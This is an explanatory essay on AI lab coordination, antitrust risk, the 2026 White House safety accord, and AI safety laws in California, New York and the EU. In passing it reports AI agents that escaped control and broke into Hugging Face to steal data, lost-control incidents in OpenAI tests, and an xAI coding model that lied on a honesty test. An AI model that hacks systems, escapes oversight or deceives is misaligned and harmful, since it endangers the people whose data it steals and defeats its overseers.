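On 18 September, plaintiffs filed a class action accusing four of Meta's rivals of agreeing to restrain output. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the plaintiffs' argument about competition is much the same as the one Zuckerberg gave for staying out.

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, a complaint has had to contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Describing companies that behave alike isn't enough, because each may have had its own reasons. The plaintiffs then have to show that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably, and that it harmed them, for instance through higher prices or fewer products. If they win, they can collect three times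 their losses.

The executives' public messages help the plaintiffs only a little with the first point. Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing, but he promised to copy only the use of evaluators. Amodei had written that parts of the plan needed government support, which suggests that he didn't think the labs already had a deal. The July petition carries even less legal risk for the labs, because the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for something. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that anyone produced less. On 29 September, 11 days after the suit, OpenAI announced a large range of new products.

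A real agreement on pace would be much riskier. Courts usually treat a bare agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal, without asking whether it had good effects, but they judge most joint technical standards case by case. Suppose the labs agree that every model must pass a particular biosecurity test before release. That agreement sets a standard for quality, and any lab can still release as many models as it likes, as soon as they pass. If the labs instead agree to release no more than one new model a year each, they are limiting output, and a lab with a second model must keep it off the market even if it is safe.

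The line between the two kinds of agreement isn't always clear. A test that takes three months delays every model by three months, and a test that no current model can pass has the same effect as a ban. Amodei's second step covers both, since it includes common standards and limits on the rate of progress.

The labs also can't justify an agreement just by arguing that less competition would make people safer. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court ruled that a defendant can't justify a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

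Antitrust suits of this size usually take years, and the parties normally fight first over whether the complaint describes an agreement at all. But the suit can influence the labs long before a judgment, because it threatens the companies whose leaders spoke in favor of coordination but not the one that refused. In most of the older cases, a company that stayed out risked losing customers, insurance or access to a market, whereas here the companies that join face the legal risk.

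### Whether to exempt the labs

Congress could remove that risk. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that coordinate on safety. How much an exemption would help depends on what it covers. The labs can probably already share test methods and incident reports if they are careful, so exempting those would mainly save them legal fees and worry. Exempting limits on training or release would make an agreed slowdown legally possible, but opponents have most reason to fear that kind of exemption.

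Their main objection is that companies could use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel. A few large labs could agree to release models less often, charge more for existing ones, and set standards that a start-up can't afford to meet. Nadella raised a similar concern when he warned that pacing "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities." Microsoft competes with those entities, so it has a commercial interest in raising the concern, though the concern could still be valid.

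Companies can also use joint safety work to do less about safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring for years to hold back pollution controls, through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on the problem. The companies settled. Without an agreement, one of them might have gained an advantage by fitting the equipment first. An exemption for AI labs could remove that kind of competition too.

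Requiring a regulator to approve each agreement, publish it and set an end date could reduce both dangers. Trout's proposal for a shared insurer, modelled on nuclear power, also relies on government approval. But a regulator that decides which limits on pace are justified could also impose them directly. The labs would then need no exemption, and Meta would have to comply.

### The accord of 29 September

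Less than two weeks after the suit, the White House produced a different kind of agreement. Zuckerberg had the idea the week before, at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He pitched it at the dinner and later drafted the text, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. His competitors signed it, although he had refused to coordinate on pace.

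Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
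2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign.

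The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The SI Force's December deadline for hiring outside auditors has since put some official pressure behind the third layer.

The president's signature doesn't protect the companies' regular meetings from antitrust law either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court ruled that officials can't make an illegal agreement legal by approving it unless Congress has given them that power. The risk is probably small if the meetings cover only tests and audits, but it would grow if the companies began to discuss how fast to develop AI.

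### Fewer members or a weaker promise

The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had both opposed a coordinated slowdown, by leaving out any limit on pace and asking for less access than Amodei had proposed. An outside auditor may visit once a year and read what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company with a badge and a laptop. Amodei overstated the similarity when he wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps".

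As a rough example, suppose five labs keep a strict standard and each make a safety effort of 8 out of 10, while an outsider makes an effort of 3. The total is 43 and the minimum is 3. If all six sign a weaker standard and each make an effort of 5, the total falls to 30 and the minimum rises to 5. The weaker standard is therefore better against misuse, which depends on the minimum, but worse against the labs' own accidents, which depend on the total.

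The weaker standard has that advantage only if it makes the outsider do more than before. If the outsider's effort was already 5, and it signed because the text required nothing more, the minimum hasn't changed and the total has fallen for no benefit. A company that drafts its own pledge is unlikely to include much it doesn't want to do. Still, the accord may have raised standards somewhere, since a company can have good monitoring but no independent board committee to oversee it.

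A lab can sign the accord and still keep a stricter promise of its own. Anthropic did both, and by November it had begun to work with embedded evaluators. A weak pledge does harm if people treat it as a substitute for a strong one. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress agrees with Sacks, it will see less need for a law, and the accord could delay regulation, as the economic theory of Responsible Care predicts.

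The accord's wide membership does not affect the pace of progress, because each of the six companies that agreed to check their models can do so without slowing development.

### The proposals of November

By November the two labs that had committed to evaluators were again asking for common limits. Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps to follow them voluntarily. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

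On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems exceed human abilities, with safety checks before labs build more capable ones. Limits on capability are easier to check than limits on speed. An evaluator can test whether a model has reached a given level, but would need an agreed measure of progress to tell whether a lab is going too fast.

A threshold also distributes the burden differently. The leading lab reaches it first and has to wait, while a lab a year behind loses nothing for a year and uses the time to catch up. This might make such a limit attractive to followers and unattractive to leaders, but OpenAI, one of the leaders, proposed it. OpenAI may have been sincerely worried. It also had a commercial reason to want the next pause to apply to everybody, because it had just been set back by two pauses that its competitors didn't share.

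Amodei's principles and OpenAI's proposal overlap enough that Anthropic and OpenAI could probably support the same rule. But neither document binds the other company, and neither addresses the objection Zuckerberg raised in September, so Meta would have to change its mind or a government would have to overrule it.

### China and open-weight models

The time a slowdown can gain depends on the fastest lab outside the agreement, so an agreement among American labs is limited by their lead over Chinese labs. If the best Chinese lab trails by six months, the American labs can gain at most six months, even if Meta joins. Trump concluded that the United States shouldn't slow down at all. Amodei concluded that it should negotiate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, which would put China further behind. Those controls could provide more time for safety, but they may also make China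 less willing to cooperate.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July petition, thinks an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and checks the other. Checking would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile, and China would have to let evaluators like Amodei's into its labs. The two governments' one modest step so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House established with China in September and Amodei praised. They can use it to warn each other about an escaped model, but it doesn't slow AI development.

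Open-weight models shorten the time that a slowdown can gain. When a developer releases a strong one, every lab can build on it the same day. The issue divided the industry just before the July petition. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed an open letter in favor of open-weight models. Amodei responded three days after the letter, warning that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

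He did call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply, so stopping it would lengthen their lag and give the leaders more room to slow down. But followers that depend on distillation also have to slow down when the leaders do. A lab that can advance without copying is the greater threat to an agreement on pace, and a crackdown wouldn't slow it.

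### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** Every lab that is close enough to catch up matters, which includes Meta and the best Chinese developers. The members of a slowdown can gain only as much time as the fastest outsider is behind.
2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone could see Meta's refusal. Outsiders can't easily see how fast a lab is going between releases. Embedded evaluators could, but only at labs that let them in, and by September two American labs had promised to.
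3. **What does compliance cost?** The accord's audits and committees cost a large company little. A real slowdown could cost a lab its lead, and even talking about one can bring an antitrust suit.
4. **How much harm can one defector do?** It can bring a slowdown to an end by catching up and setting the pace itself. It does much less harm to safeguards, which the other labs can keep for their own models.
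5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** Nothing penalizes a lab for refusing to slow down. The accord is morally binding at most, the president opposes a slowdown, and antitrust law threatens the labs that agree to one. An exemption would remove that threat, but it wouldn't make an outsider join.

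## Laws that make safety frameworks binding

Some governments now require AI labs to publish safety frameworks and follow them, though no law limits how fast the labs may develop AI. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The European Union regulates the most capable models directly and offers companies a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Governments can fine a lab under these laws for ignoring its published framework. They have more trouble with a lab that writes a weak framework or operates in a country where they can't enforce their laws.

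### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies models that could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover safeguards, security, outside evaluators, and the risks from models that only the company's own staff use.

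When the company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

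Mistral and Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks but never did, and they faced no penalty. California law requires companies that meet its thresholds to publish one.

However, the most notorious accident of SB 53's first year, the July break-in at Hugging Face, triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the AI agents that broke in stole data but hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

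### How New York and the EU differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's thresholds and much of its wording. The main differences are that companies have only 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office can add reporting rules without waiting for the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside evaluations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

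The EU's AI Act applies to more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the EU |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | $500 million | None |
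| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
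| Minimum safeguards | None | None | A general duty to reduce serious risks |

Which labs a law covers depends heavily on its threshold. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because labs often keep their computing budgets secret. A lab slightly behind the leaders may well fall under the EU's law but not California's.

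The fines differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Weakening a framework before following it

California and New York require AI companies to describe their safety thresholds and safeguards, but set no minimum standard for them. Each company chooses its own and can change them. California's SB 53 gives a company 30 days after an important change to publish the new version with a justification. A lab could apparently loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and tell the public at the end of the month.

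In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul pledges. SB 53 was not yet in force. California could now take such a dispute to court, but xAI could avoid one by exempting coding models from its rule before the release.

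A binding framework also gives a company a reason to promise less, because specific promises are easier to break than vague ones and breaking one could lead to a fine. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without tying them to particular safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and SB 53 was not an obstacle.

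Higher fines alone wouldn't solve this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in. A large fine would add to that pressure as long as the company that would pay it also decides whether its model has those capabilities.

The EU law sets minimum duties, though vague ones, that a company can't remove by rewriting its safety framework. The company must evaluate its most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But it has considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator who disagrees has to show that the company's judgment was unreasonable.

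### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) explained at the time that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new document. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival is careless is in the Preparedness Framework.

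OpenAI's legal document covers the loss of human control over a model and the manipulation of people, and its voluntary Preparedness Framework has no category for either. SB 53 mentions loss of control and the EU code covers both, so the law seems to have made OpenAI address risks that its voluntary policy left out.

OpenAI may not have followed the framework, though. The framework sorts each risk into three tiers, and the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by releasing models without publishing their tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of all three models under the Preparedness Framework, and it might argue that it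 had promised to use the tiers but not to publish them. If a court found one violation per release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, which is trivial for a company of its size.

An independent auditor could settle such disputes sooner, but lawmakers dropped compulsory outside evaluations from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them. In September 2026 California created a system for approving AI auditors and a register that auditors must join from 2029. Neither law forces a lab to hire an auditor, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend stronger measures, including compulsory verification and a way to shut models down. On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,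 2026). California may therefore later add the minimum standard that SB 53 lacks.

### Meta and xAI refuse the European code

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, a year before its separate code on marking AI content. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

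Meta and xAI must still comply with the AI Act, despite refusing to sign all or part of the code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta has to convince the European Commission that its own methods are good enough, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission has warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

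So far, refusing to sign has probably meant little more than extra legal work for the two companies. The EU doesn't fine companies for declining to sign, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Its investigations usually take much longer than the four months since then, so it is too early to tell whether refusing will hurt the companies.

Anthropic and Google both announced that they would sign the code after Meta had refused. They had little to gain by copying Meta, because the same law would apply to them either way and they would lose the easiest way to show compliance. This is one of the clearest cases in which other firms kept to a standard after a large rival openly refused it, and the law behind the code is the most likely reason. Meta later signed a different code, on marking AI content.

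### California sues OpenAI

Courts can also hold a lab responsible for harm that no AI law covers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both are much older than SB 53, which leaves other legal remedies in place. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, after telling the public about only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".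 OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major lab had found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the two would owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

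A public nuisance claim can apply to a company that has never signed anything, because it concerns the danger the company creates. A deception claim depends on what the company told the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, an argument he could hardly make against a lab that had given none. Deception law is therefore useful against a lab that signs a standard and ignores it, but it may also encourage other labs to promise as little as possible.

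A lab that loses in court also risks falling behind rivals that can go on as before. Four nonprofits tried to avoid this problem in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in one case. If a judge restrained all five, none would lose ground to the others. But persuading a judge to restrain an industry's leading firms will be much harder than showing that one company was careless in July.

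Liability works best against harms that a company can afford to pay for. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts also usually act after the harm, whereas a safety framework is supposed to prevent it.

### Developers abroad and published weights

SB 53 also applies to companies based outside California, and the RAISE Act covers models that people develop, deploy or operate in New York. To enforce these laws against a foreign company, a state needs something it can take away, such as money in an American bank or access to American customers. Alibaba has business in the United States to lose, but a small foreign lab that publishes its model for anyone to download might have nothing there, and probably wouldn't meet the revenue threshold anyway.

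The EU has more power over foreign companies that want European customers, because it can restrict a model in its large market or withdraw it. But this doesn't stop someone in Europe from downloading the model from a website hosted elsewhere.

SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a large developer has to report on its risk assessments at that point. The state can later fine the developer for breaking its framework, but it can't recall the copies. The rules on marking AI content have the same weakness. A law that covers published weights has to work before release, but SB 53 lets the developer decide what a model must pass before then.

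### Federal moves to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with one light national standard. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. That December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

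The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms gives way to federal law. If Congress overrode state requirements without replacing them, safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States. Labs that sell in Europe would still have to meet the EU's requirements there.

Anthropic wrote its own bill and was circulating it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, so a lab might be able to choose a lenient evaluator. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state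 laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court requirement would make the regulator much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which closed Peach Bottom without having to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. But a court can protect companies from arbitrary orders. In June, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend a model without going to a judge first. A compromise would let a regulator stop a release at once and give the company a quick hearing afterwards.

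Critics of the bill also have to compare it with having no federal law. A modest federal law that covered every large American lab might protect people better than strict laws in three states that Congress could override or the courts could strike down. It would be worse if it removed the states' rules and put little in their place. Whether a federal law would be an improvement depends mostly on whether it lets states set stricter rules.

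### The Manchester Compact

State and federal laws can't do much about a lab that has no business in the country. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* describes a proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

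The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States, China and the EU, which are home to all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. If each government applied the compact to its own labs, DeepSeek and Meta would face similar rules even though neither company's government could effectively regulate the other company. The compact would also weaken the argument that a country can't restrain its labs while others race ahead.

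However, a country can stay out of an agreement as easily as a company can. Burnham's list of subjects includes no penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for countries that stay out. In September, Trump rejected any slowdown, though he might accept incident reports and independent checks, which don't limit a lab's pace. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. If the talks fail, Britain could end up with neither an international agreement nor its own law.

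### Whether these laws protect large companies or slow useful work

Opponents argue that safety laws favor incumbents, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than smaller rivals. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the state's audit laws because it feared a patchwork of conflicting standards. State rules already differ, and a lab that has an accident could have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California, under slightly different definitions.

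SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid much of the problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the framework requirement. The large labs also don't seem to have wanted expensive rules to keep out competitors, since the proposals for compulsory outside evaluations failed amid industry opposition. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a wrongdoer needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, and a small company could supply it. It is difficult for lawmakers to close that gap and still protect start-ups from the burden. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that a law covering smaller developers may be needed later.

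The other common objection is that detailed rules would slow useful work and soon be out of date. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too quickly for politicians to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, makes the related argument that California should let companies design their own safeguards, require them to disclose evidence, and have public bodies check it, so that later laws can draw on what the state learns.

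That approach has already produced some evidence, including the discovery that SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow. But California learned this from an accident that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Gallagher replies to Ball that neither politicians nor the labs need to write the technical rules. In American accounting, an independent board of experts sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar board for AI could update its tests every few months, and a lab could no longer lower the standard by editing its own document.

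SB 53 probably slows useful work only slightly, because it mainly requires paperwork that the leading labs already produced. For the same reason, it probably changed their behavior less than its supporters hoped. A law with real minimum safeguards would cost more and delay some models, and the case for it depends on how likely those models are to cause serious harm.

### The five questions

1. **How many firms matter?** California and New York regulate a handful of the largest developers. The EU covers more, but a capable lab below the thresholds or outside these markets can still do the harm the laws aim to prevent.
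2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone can see whether a large lab has published a framework or refused the EU's code. A regulator needs incident reports, whistleblowers or outside auditors to find out whether the lab follows it, and the American laws leave audits optional except in Illinois.
3. **What does compliance cost?** A framework and reports cost a large lab little, and it can keep the cost down by promising little. The EU's duty to reduce serious risks could cost much more if the Commission enforces it strictly.
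4. **How much harm can one defector do?** A lab outside the reach of the law can still supply every wrongdoer. Inside it, one refusal does little damage to the membership, since Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code after Meta refused.
5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its revenue and withdraw its model. American state fines are tiny by comparison, but a lawsuit over actual harm could cost a great deal more. Congress could remove the state laws altogether.
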